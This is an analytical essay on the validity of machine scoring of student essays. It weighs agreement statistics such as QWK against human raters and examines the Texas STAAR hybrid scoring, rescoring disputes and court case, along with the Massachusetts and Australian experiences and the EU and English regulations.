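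These figures help the case for machine scoring. With a correlation of 0.55 between essays, averaging two essays would give a reliability of 2 × 0.55/(1 + 0.55) = 0.71. Removing all rater error from a single essay would give about the same reliability, 0.55/0.78 = 0.71. If cheap scoring lets examiners set a second essay, and the machine is about as accurate as a human rater, students could gain as much from the second essay as from error-free raters.

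A supporter of machine scoring can also argue that people have relied on the later links for decades, and that a machine inherits them by agreeing with human raters. This would be right if the two sets of scores were identical. When they differ, it depends on what the machine misses. Suppose human scores correlate 0.50 with later course grades, and machine scores correlate r with human scores. The machine's correlation with course grades must then lie within

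0.50r ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − 0.50²)].

| Machine's correlation with human scores | Possible correlation with course grades |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.12 to 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 to 0.62 |

The ends of these ranges are unlikely in practice. But a machine's scores could correlate at 0.80 with human scores, a good result on ASAP, and still be unrelated to later performance. Rater error usually keeps the correlation well below 0.99, so better agreement alone can't show that machine scores predict later performance as well as human scores do. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), who studied e-rater on the GRE, therefore say that evidence from other measures of writing is also critical.

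### Evidence for the human scores

The first link also depends on the raters. Bennett and Zhang argue that before an exam board uses human scores as the sole standard for a machine, it should make a separate validity argument for the human scores. They list eight things to check:

- whether students' work on the task draws on the intended skill
- whether the rubric covers that skill fully
- whether raters follow the rubric
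- whether they agree on several statistics
- whether they handle unusually creative or deceptive essays correctly
- whether scores carry over to other tasks
- whether scores relate as expected to other measures
- whether all this holds for every major group of students

High agreement can hide a failure on the third point. Raters who want to save effort can give middling scores to nearly every essay, or score by length, and still agree with each other.

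Students wrote the essays for six of the eight ASAP prompts on paper, and someone transcribed them later. If an exam board moves such a test to computers, slow typists may put effort into typing that they would otherwise put into their argument. Human raters and the machine could then agree closely on scores that partly reflect typing skill.

For the GRE, researchers have gathered evidence on most of these points. In one study, 861 graduate teachers rated writing tasks in a survey, and test developers judged that the rubric suited almost all the important ones. In another, of about 526,000 essays, raters' scores depended only very weakly on the scores they had just given. There was much less evidence on how raters reach their judgements. ASAP's grades come from state school tests, and when Bennett and Zhang wrote in 2016, no American state school test had published research of comparable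 scope.

They admit that few testing programs have the resources to check everything on their list. The lack of research on human raters weakens the argument that a machine must be good because it agrees with them. It does not show that machines are better or that human scores are bad, but a state that has never studied its raters has little evidence for using either human or machine scores.

### Five kinds of evidence and three numbers

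The best-known guidance on when to use machine scores is a 2012 ETS paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. It calls for five kinds of evidence, which fit Kane's chain fairly well. Two concern the first link. The scorer's capabilities should suit the purpose of the test, and its scores should agree with human ones. The scores should also generalize across tasks and versions of the test, and relate to independent measures of the same ability. Finally, the exam program should examine the consequences for test takers as a whole and for groups among them.

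In practice the numerical rules for agreement have had more influence than the other four parts. Casabianca and colleagues summarise them:

- QWK, or the correlation, between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Machine-human agreement should be less than 0.10 below human-human agreement.
- The standardised mean difference should be less than 0.15.

The rules are still in use. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) cites the framework to support calling a QWK above 0.70 generally acceptable in operational scoring and one above 0.80 strong. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* also includes QWK among its measures.

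The reasoning behind 0.70 is that 0.70² = 0.49, so the scoring model accounts for about half of the variation in scores and error accounts for the rest. But some of that error comes from the human rater. If the machine's scores have the same mean and spread as one rater's, dividing its squared QWK with that rater by the QWK between two raters gives the share of the variation in true scores that the machine accounts for. The next table shows that share for a machine that barely meets the first two rules.

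| QWK between two raters | Lowest acceptable machine QWK | True-score variation explained by the machine | Explained by one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 82% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 61% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 71% | 90% |

To pass, the machine has to be far more accurate than the human raters if they are inconsistent, but it can be far less accurate than they are if they are consistent.

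Both problems appear on ASAP. On Prompt 8, the median engine in 2012 had a QWK of 0.68, which fails the first rule even though the two raters' QWK with each other was only 0.61. On Prompt 4 it passed, although it was well below the raters' 0.85. NPCR meets both QWK rules on all eight prompts, including Prompt 2, where an extra human rater would clearly do better.

The reasoning is also weak because a correlation of 0.70 doesn't show which half of the variation the machine explains. Essay length alone correlates with ASAP scores at 0.70 on average, so a program that only counted words could meet the correlation rule on some prompts. I would want an explanation for a scorer that fell below 0.70, but I would give reaching that level little weight as evidence that a scorer is good enough.

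The limit on mean differences has a similar problem, because the effect of a given difference depends on how the score is used. Suppose an essay alone decides who passes, scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the average. A machine that is too lenient by 0.15 standard deviations raises the pass rate from 50 to 56 per cent, which is about 3,000 extra passes among 50,000 students. But in a test of English for schoolchildren, a picture-description task that Casabianca and colleagues studied was worth only 2 of the 43 points on the reading and writing sections. The same standardised difference there would add less than a tenth of a point to a student's total.

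Later users can also overlook that Williamson and colleagues wrote their specific guidelines for machine scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests. In that setting, as on the GRE, a person also reads the essay. When a machine replaces that person, no human score remains to check the machine's, so meeting the guidelines cannot by itself justify the replacement.

ETS has since moved away from fixed limits. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) advises that there is generally no single acceptable threshold, because the right one depends on the test's design, the ability it measures, how people will use the scores and what harm could follow. This is sensible, but it makes it easier for an exam board to choose a threshold that its preferred scorer meets. Setting the threshold before seeing the results would prevent this.

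### Is evidence about the construct necessary?

Shermis, who led the 2012 study, described agreement between machine and human scores as a small part of validation in a 2014 article, and acknowledged that the study had left other questions untested. His position is closer to his critics' than the 2012 newspaper coverage suggests.

Bennett and his colleague Isaac Bejar argued in 1998 that automated scoring is "not only the scoring", because using a machine can change the rest of the test. Bennett and Zhang give the example of the program in which students write. A program that lets students add tables, figures and bulleted lists allows them to work much as they do in school, but it makes their essays harder for a machine to score. Restricting students to plain text makes scoring easier, but the test then covers less of what they do. These researchers consider agreement with human raters necessary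 but far from sufficient. A scorer could match the raters perfectly on the plain-text test, and that agreement would not show what the test had lost.

Many writing teachers object more fundamentally. The National Council of Teachers of English, an American association, issued a statement against machine scoring in 2013. One version of the objection, which Ellis Page and Nancy Petersen called "humanistic" in 1995, is that a computer will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does, so nobody should accept its judgement. Agreement statistics cannot answer this objection, because it would apply even if every machine score matched the human one.

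Some objections from the same field are about what software can do. In an essay first published in 2003, the writing scholar Michael Williamson (2024) reports a colleague's view that artificial intelligence had offered English classrooms little because it was not sophisticated enough. Better language models can weaken that objection, but not the humanistic one.

The humanistic objection is strongest when students write to be read, as in a class where the teacher responds to their ideas. It is weaker for a state test. Students addressed the Prompt 1 letter to newspaper readers, but a paid rater with a rubric read it. Refusing machines would also leave human raters with a great deal to read. Bennett and Zhang imagined 24 million American students a year each writing one essay for the Common Core tests. With two raters per essay and a third for about 5 per cent, the essays would need nearly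 50 million readings, compared with about 26 million that ETS handled across all its tests in 2011. Using only one rater for most essays would cut the number by almost half, but some states might still drop the essay.

Some developers think the measurement researchers ask for too much. West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield, who worked on automated scoring at the education company Turnitin, argued that a scorer can earn trust without explicit evidence about the construct. They were concerned mainly with classroom software built on newer machine-learning methods, which can use thousands of features that nobody chose for their meaning. It is hard to argue that each of these features represents part of writing skill. In a classroom, a student can ignore an inaccurate score on a draft and a teacher can overrule it, so checking that the software helps students revise may be enough.

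The same argument is less convincing for a graduation exam. Martin O'Leary, a glacier scientist who came sixth in the Kaggle contest, told Reuters that the number of commas was a very strong predictor of an essay's score. His program's mean QWK was almost 0.80, less than 0.02 behind the winner's. Counting commas may do little harm if a state only wants an average and nobody knows about the method. But making a diploma depend on the score gives teachers a reason to find out what the machine counts and students a reason to add commas.

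To judge that risk, an exam board needs to know how the scorer works. Bennett and Zhang object to vendors that keep their methods secret while offering agreement with raters as their main evidence. Controlled edits like those described earlier can partly make up for this secrecy, since testers can see how scores change without needing access to the code, but they only cover the weaknesses that someone thinks to test.

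### What generative models add

A scorer based on a large language model needs all the evidence above and some that older scorers did not need. Its score for the same essay can vary between runs, so an exam board has to measure that variation. Suppose the scores from two runs correlate at 0.90. Averaging four runs would raise the reliability to 4 × 0.90/(1 + 3 × 0.90) = 0.97, but would take four times the computation. Averaging would not remove a bias that recurs in every run.

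The wording of the instructions is also part of the scorer. A board might try 20 wordings on the same 500 essays and keep the best. If every wording had a true QWK of 0.75, and the estimates had independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the best would score about 0.79 by luck. The inflation would be smaller in practice because the wordings are tested on the same essays, but the board would still need new essays for the final test. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* applies a more principled method to the wording. Developers begin with what they want to claim about a student and work back to what in the essay would support the claim, so each instruction has a justification besides a higher QWK.

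Public essays are a questionable final test for these models. ASAP's training essays and their scores have been online since 2012, so a language model may have been trained on them, in which case a high QWK could partly reflect memorization. Testing on essays that have never been online would avoid this problem.

Updates are harder to manage. A board can keep an old copy of a model with downloadable weights, but not of a commercial one. If a new version recognises good arguments that the old one missed, average scores may rise from one year to the next even if students write no better. The Center for Assessment cites simulations in which scores became less comparable over time, and calls for research on real tests. Rescoring a fixed set of old essays with each new version would let the board detect such a shift and adjust for it.

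Each new task also needs its own check, even with a language model. This is a large part of why the Center says "every item is its own research project". The amount of checking should depend on the decision, but the claims to check are much the same for any exam where a machine would replace the raters.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What ASAP supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The machine gives the score a trained rater would give | Agreement with two independent raters on new essays | Two raters' scores for most public essays, though official grades follow different rules |
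| That score reflects the rubric | Studies of how raters decide; controlled edits | Rubrics and essays to edit, but no record of raters' reasoning |
| The student would do about as well on similar tasks | Several essays by each student | Nothing; holding out a prompt tests the scorer, not the student |
| The score reflects writing outside the test | Coursework or other independent measures | Nothing |
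| The score is equally accurate for different groups | Scores and group membership for enough students | Nothing; ASAP 2.0 adds demographic data |
| The decision based on the score is sound | Error rates at the pass mark; effects on students and teaching | Scores for simulating a pass mark, but no real decisions |
| The score means the same next year | Repeated scoring of fixed essays after every update | Essays to rescore, though language models may have seen them |

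## What has happened where machines score real exams?

Exams use machine scores in four ways. A machine can check a human grade without contributing to it. It can serve as one of two raters, so its score counts towards the result. It can grade most responses alone while people grade or check the rest, which is called hybrid scoring. Or it can grade every response alone.

On the GRE, e-rater's score counts only if it is close to the human rater's, and otherwise serves as a check. Texas uses a hybrid of machine and human scoring for its state tests. Machines grade the writing and speaking on the Duolingo English Test, an online test that many universities accept from foreign applicants, although people review the recordings for cheating.

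The machine's role determines how much harm a bad score can do. Suppose a machine gives an essay two points too few. On the GRE, the gap between its score and the human rater's would normally bring in a second rater, and the student would lose nothing. In Texas, the student would lose the two points unless the system happened to send that essay to a person. On a test scored by machine alone, only an appeal or a later audit could correct the score.

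Defenders of machine scoring in one role sometimes cite its use in a different role as a precedent. Most Texas essays get no human score, but ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*, a blog post from a Texas education service centre, reassures readers that scoring engines are a fundamental part of exams like the GRE and TOEFL, even though every GRE essay has a human score.

### How Texas grades an essay

In 2023 Texas redesigned STAAR, its tests for students from third grade to high school. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the new version had six to seven times as many written responses and that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year. The state introduced an automated scorer in December 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024.

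The state defends machine scoring mainly on cost and speed. Its spokesperson said that hand scoring would require four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results, according to *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026). In spring 2024 the machine alone graded about seven million reading and writing responses, so the saving was at most about $3 per response. The state's director of student assessment told The Texas Tribune that the state wanted to keep as many written responses as it could, which is the benefit the Hewlett Foundation had hoped for in 2012.

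The testing company Cambium Assessment built the engine and trains it on about 3,000 field-test responses to each question, each scored by two people. The engine measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and other signs of writing quality, along with features related to meaning. The essay rubric has two parts, Ideas (0 to 3) and Conventions (0 to 2). For each part, Cambium trains one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second rater's. The reported score for each part is the sum of the two predictions, so an essay can earn up to 6 points for Ideas and 4 for Conventions.

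The engine uses both models' probabilities to find the most likely sum of their two scores. Suppose the first model gives scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for Ideas probabilities of 10, 30, 50 and 10 per cent, and the second gives them 0, 40, 50 and 10 per cent. Each model's most likely score is 2, and adding those would give 4. But a sum of 3 has a probability of 36 per cent and a sum of 4 only 32 per cent, so the student gets a 3.

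A few days after testing ends, Cambium retrains the models on responses from that year's students and rescores everything. This keeps the engine current with how students write and how raters grade. The Texas Education Agency notes that in 2024 the retraining data were mainly responses on which the two raters agreed. The engine therefore had relatively few difficult cases to learn from.

The table shows what happened to the 3.2 million essays from spring 2024.

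| Route | Share of essays | Final score from |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, under nine words, mostly copied, or similar | 10.0% | Fixed rules, always zero |
| Random check | 9.0% | People |
| Unfamiliar vocabulary or unusual scores | 3.7% | Expert raters |
| Low confidence | 16.5% | People |
| All others | About 61% | Engine |

A separate statistical model estimates how confident the engine is in each score. Cambium trains this model on essays held back from the main training, using them to find which patterns of probabilities tend to accompany a match with the human score. The model then ranks the new essays by confidence, and the lowest tenth go to human raters. The share in the table is higher than a tenth because the original and retrained engines each flagged their own lowest tenth. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that low-confidence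 essays are often on the border between two scores, like the one in the example above.

A weakness of this method is that the cutoff is a rank, so each version of the engine flags about a tenth of the essays on every question, however well it scores them. If it scored one question poorly, most of its doubtful scores on that question would still stand, and the random check would have to reveal the problem.

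### How well the engine agrees with people

Before introducing the engine, Texas tested it on responses from spring 2023, which people had scored in full. The Texas Education Agency's report on spring 2024 is more informative because it covers live scoring. The ranges below cover the eight essay questions, one for each grade from 3 to 10.

| Essays | Part | Exact agreement | Two or more points apart | QWK |
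|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | Ideas (0–6) | 49–59% | 7–13% | 0.86–0.92 |
| Random check | Conventions (0–4) | 54–61% | 7–12% | 0.81–0.88 |
| Low confidence | Ideas (0–6) | 33–50% | 10–29% | 0.51–0.76 |
| Low confidence | Conventions (0–4) | 27–44% | 9–30% | 0.38–0.67 |

The random check gives a fairer comparison than most of ASAP, because the state compared each model with a single rater and the two raters with each other. The second model agreed with a rater more closely than the two raters agreed with each other on all 16 scores (eight essays with two parts each), by 0.03 to 0.07 QWK. The first model did so on 12 scores and was slightly behind the raters on the other four.

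When Texas grades an essay by hand, though, it uses two raters, so the engine replaces both. Uto's method allows a rough comparison between the engine and the pair. On the grade 7 essay, the raters' QWK for Ideas was 0.79, which gives their combined score a reliability of 0.88. The engine's QWK with that combined score was 0.90. The engine's scores therefore account for about 0.90²/0.88 = 92 per cent of the variation in true scores, compared with 88 per cent for the raters' combined score. By the same calculation, the engine matches or beats the pair on 15 of the 16 scores.

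This is strong evidence for the state, though the method assumes that the raters' errors are random and unshared. The sample also leaves out the automatic zeros, and Cambium had used about a sixth of it for retraining. But it includes essays that the engine would have scored with low confidence, so agreement is probably higher on the essays that the engine grades alone.

The low-confidence results show that the routing sends people the essays that the engine scores much less accurately. Human raters also agreed less with each other on these essays. Their QWK was 0.27 lower on average than in the random check, partly because the scores were less spread out. Sending these essays to people spares students the engine's least accurate scores, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate grade.

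The engine's average scores for groups of students were also close to the human averages. For students still learning English, the engine's scores averaged 0.04 standard deviations above the human scores for Ideas and 0.01 above for Conventions. No group's average gap exceeded 0.04.

### The dispute over zeros

Zeros rose sharply in the first round of machine scoring, in December 2023. According to the teachers' union Texas AFT, about eight in ten written responses on the English II exam got no points. About a quarter got none the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. The state replied that most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score.

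That explains only part of the increase. Defender Network reports that in spring 2023, 19 per cent of high school students taking the test for the first time got a zero on their essays, as did half of those retaking it. If everyone in December had been retaking the test and had done as badly as those retaking it in spring, about 50 per cent would have got zeros, not 80. The December group may have been weaker still, or the question harder. But Lewisville, a district where some students take the test for the first time in December, also saw what its superintendent called a "drastic increase". The state also pointed out that zeros were easier to get on the redesigned test, but that test was already in use in spring 2023.

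The complaints continued after the spring 2024 tests. In The Austin Chronicle's *Can Confidence in the STAAR Test Get Any Lower?* (2024), a former teacher objects that 48 per cent of the state's fifth graders got a zero on the essay, and that a machine had given the zeros. NBC DFW reported that 45 to 50 per cent of students in Dallas got zeros, depending on grade level.

The state has a much better answer here, because replacing the engine with human raters would probably have increased the number of zeros. In the random check, people gave 47 per cent of the fifth-grade essays a zero for Ideas, while the engine gave a zero to 38 per cent of the same essays. People gave more zeros for Ideas than the engine in every grade, though in some grades the difference was only one or two percentage points.

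The comparison can't show whether the zeros were deserved. Cambium had retrained the engine on that year's human scores, so if raters had become harsher since 2023, the engine would have scored more harshly too. To check whether raters had changed, the state could ask the 2024 raters to regrade some essays from spring 2023 without seeing the original scores.

### Requests for rescoring

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to grade the response again. Regrading can raise the score but can't lower it. The state charges $50 unless the score changes.

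Menchaca reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Dallas says it alone sent in more than 4,600 answers in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Menchaca's figure for that year, though Dallas may have counted other subjects or test dates. The head of a Texas centre on school accountability attributes the increase to superintendents and the press spreading the word, so the increase is not evidence that scoring got worse.

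The state raised nearly 6,200 scores in 2025, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), and more than 13,300 in 2026. The success rate of rescore requests fell from about 29 to 21 per cent, as one would expect if districts submitted the most doubtful scores first and less doubtful ones later.

At one Dallas high school, 22 of the 59 tests sent for rescoring received higher scores. Seven students went from failing English to passing, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial course. But the principal doubted that many parents there would risk the $50 fee, so students depend on their district to pay. If the fee was still $50 in 2026, the unsuccessful requests that year cost about $2.6 million.

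A higher score on regrading does not prove that the first score was a mistake. In the 2024 random check, people and the engine gave different scores for Ideas on 41 to 51 per cent of essays, but their averages were nearly equal, so the human score must have been higher on roughly 20 to 25 per cent. If the state regraded machine-scored essays at random and kept only the increases, about the same share would go up on Ideas alone, even if the engine were as accurate as the raters. Requests for regrading in 2026 succeeded no more often than this, though they probably included short answers, on which scores change less often.

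The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain. About 70 per cent of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring from across the state received higher scores. In Dallas, 85 per cent of roughly 450 tests did, and in nearly 40 per cent of cases the score rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Districts may have submitted only tests whose scores looked wrong, so these percentages aren't error rates. But increases that large suggest a fault in either the original scoring or the rescoring, not ordinary disagreement.

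### Who made more mistakes?

Machines had given 58 per cent of the scores that the state raised in 2026, and people had given the other 42 per cent. People grade only about a quarter of all responses, so they seem to have made a disproportionate share of the mistakes. If people still graded 28 per cent of responses, as they did in spring 2024, a human score was almost twice as likely as a machine score to be raised.

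People get harder essays, so this doesn't show that they are less accurate. More than half of the essays they graded in 2024 came to them because the engine had low confidence, and raters disagree more often on such essays. The engine grades most of the responses, so the 58 per cent doesn't show that it is worse either.

The requests are not a random sample, and Menchaca's figures don't show how many concerned machine scores. If 80 per cent did, the state raised 15 per cent of the disputed machine scores and 43 per cent of the disputed human ones. If 40 per cent did, it raised 30 per cent of the disputed machine scores and 14 per cent of the human ones. The two rates are equal if the share was 58 per cent. Even if the share were known, the requests wouldn't show how many undisputed scores were wrong, or how many scores were too high, since districts have no reason to report those.

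The state also uses a percentage that is weak evidence of accuracy. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a fuller copy of Menchaca's article, reports that fewer than 0.5 per cent of written reading responses changed score. More than 3.2 million students took the tests, and there was only about one rescoring request for every 50 of them, so no one regraded the vast majority of responses.

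The state could use the random check to measure a real error rate, because those responses have both machine and human scores. A panel of experts could grade 2,000 of them without seeing those scores. The state could then count how often the machine and the original raters were wrong, in both directions and on the same essays, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. It would need a second random sample, drawn from the low-confidence essays, to measure how accurate people are on the hard cases they usually get.

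### The 27,200 other corrections

In another set of corrections, in September 2026, the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students on the reading tests, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The changes concerned "text entry" questions, where a student types a number, a word or a phrase. The engine grades only longer answers, and a state spokesperson said it had scored none of the text entry answers.

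Experts had looked for answers that the original marking rules did not cover. The spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the correct answer is "first". This figure should not be added to the 13,300 raised scores or used as evidence against automated essay scoring.

The two figures also come from different procedures. The September review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on 1.7 per cent of them without anyone having to ask or pay. Written answers are rescored only when a student's district or parents request it. A student with a wrong score on a typed word therefore had a better chance of a correction than one with a wrong score on an essay.

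### The Texas lawsuit

Texas uses STAAR results to grade schools and districts from A to F, and five failing years in a row can lead to a state takeover. A group of districts sued in 2024, arguing in their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) that the education commissioner had introduced computer scoring without ensuring that scores would stay valid and reliable. A lower court blocked the grades, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that ruling on 3 July 2025 in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

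The court found that the state's experts had supported the engine's validity and reliability in detail. One of them was Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor on a committee that advises Texas on its tests. He testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than to the scoring system.

The districts had cited the large share of rescored tests whose scores rose. Chief Justice Scott Brister answered that rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'", according to the Longview News-Journal's quotation from the opinion. He was correct about the districts' evidence, which came from tests they had selected themselves. But if the state had several experts independently score each essay in a random sample, it could usually find out which score was right.

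The ruling left the engine in place. A bill filed in the Texas House that summer would have banned AI from scoring written answers. Dallas's superintendent wanted changes that would let families trust the results, but did not ask for a ban.

### The Massachusetts error

In Massachusetts, a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the 2025 state tests, called MCAS, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The article says this affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be almost ten per district.

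A teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed in mid-July that some students' scores did not fit their essays. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and an assistant superintendent who reread it gave it a 6. The state then had its contractor, Cognia, regrade the affected essays, and said it had resolved the problem by early August, before families received full reports.

People had also been scoring 10 per cent of the essays as a check. If the sample was random, about 140 of the faulty scores should have been among the 75,000 essays they read, few enough to miss easily. If people and the machine normally differed by two or more points on 5 per cent of essays, the check would already contain 3,750 differences that large, and 140 more would hardly change the overall agreement. The fault would have been easier to spot if it affected only a few questions or batches and someone had examined each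 of those separately.

The Lowell official suggested that checking 10 per cent might not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger check would help, but would have the same weakness if the state looked only at averages. It would be cheaper to have a person read every essay that gets a zero when its writer did well on the rest of the test.

Such failures could affect many students elsewhere. A New Jersey official said that machines alone had scored about 90 per cent of essays on the state's tests the previous year, according to a newsletter from the vendor ClassCloud.

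### Australia's decision against machine scoring

Australia considered machine scoring for NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests that students take in years 3, 5, 7 and 9. ACARA, the agency responsible for the tests, had several commercial engines grade persuasive essays that people had already marked. It reported in 2015 that the engines agreed with the markers about as well as markers agreed with each other, and it planned to introduce machine scoring as the tests moved online.

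The New South Wales teachers' union commissioned a critique from Perelman, which appeared in 2017. He argued that agreement on persuasive essays was weak evidence that the engines could score stories, which NAPLAN students may also have to write. He also objected that ACARA had not properly tested whether students could fool the engines or whether the engines scored different groups fairly. He warned that teachers would prepare students to write for a machine. In December 2017, the federal, state and territory education ministers decided against machine scoring, and people continued to mark the writing test.

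Perelman's objections about missing evidence were reasonable, though the union that paid for his critique had an interest in the outcome, as did the companies whose engines ACARA tested. Texas has since supplied some of that evidence for its own engine by publishing results for individual essay questions and student groups. It has not published comparable tests of whether students can fool the engine.

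Australia and Texas both had studies reporting good agreement but chose differently, so the ministers' decision does not show that the engines were inaccurate. NAPLAN already had a working system of human markers, whereas Texas had just multiplied the number of responses it had to grade.

### What the law requires

American federal law requires state tests to be valid and reliable but does not specify whether a person or a machine must score them. States therefore have wide discretion, as the Texas ruling illustrates.

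The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. An essay scorer trained on human grades would normally fall into this category, because the Act defines AI broadly enough to include programs that learn to make predictions from data. Texas officials have resisted calling their engine artificial intelligence, but that would make little difference under the Act.

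The Act allows high-risk systems under certain conditions. The developer must manage risks, use suitable training data, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. An exam authority that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell students that it is in use. Students can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Hybrid scoring could meet these conditions, since the Act does not require a person to read every essay.

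The Act exempts some systems that only review work a person has already completed, as long as they do not replace or influence the human judgement without proper review. This exemption might cover a program that only flags doubtful human grades, but it would not cover one that gives most students their final grade.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for this category to 2 December 2027. EU data protection law already gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing.

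England is stricter about the fourth role. Its exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates, though exam boards may use AI to check human marking.
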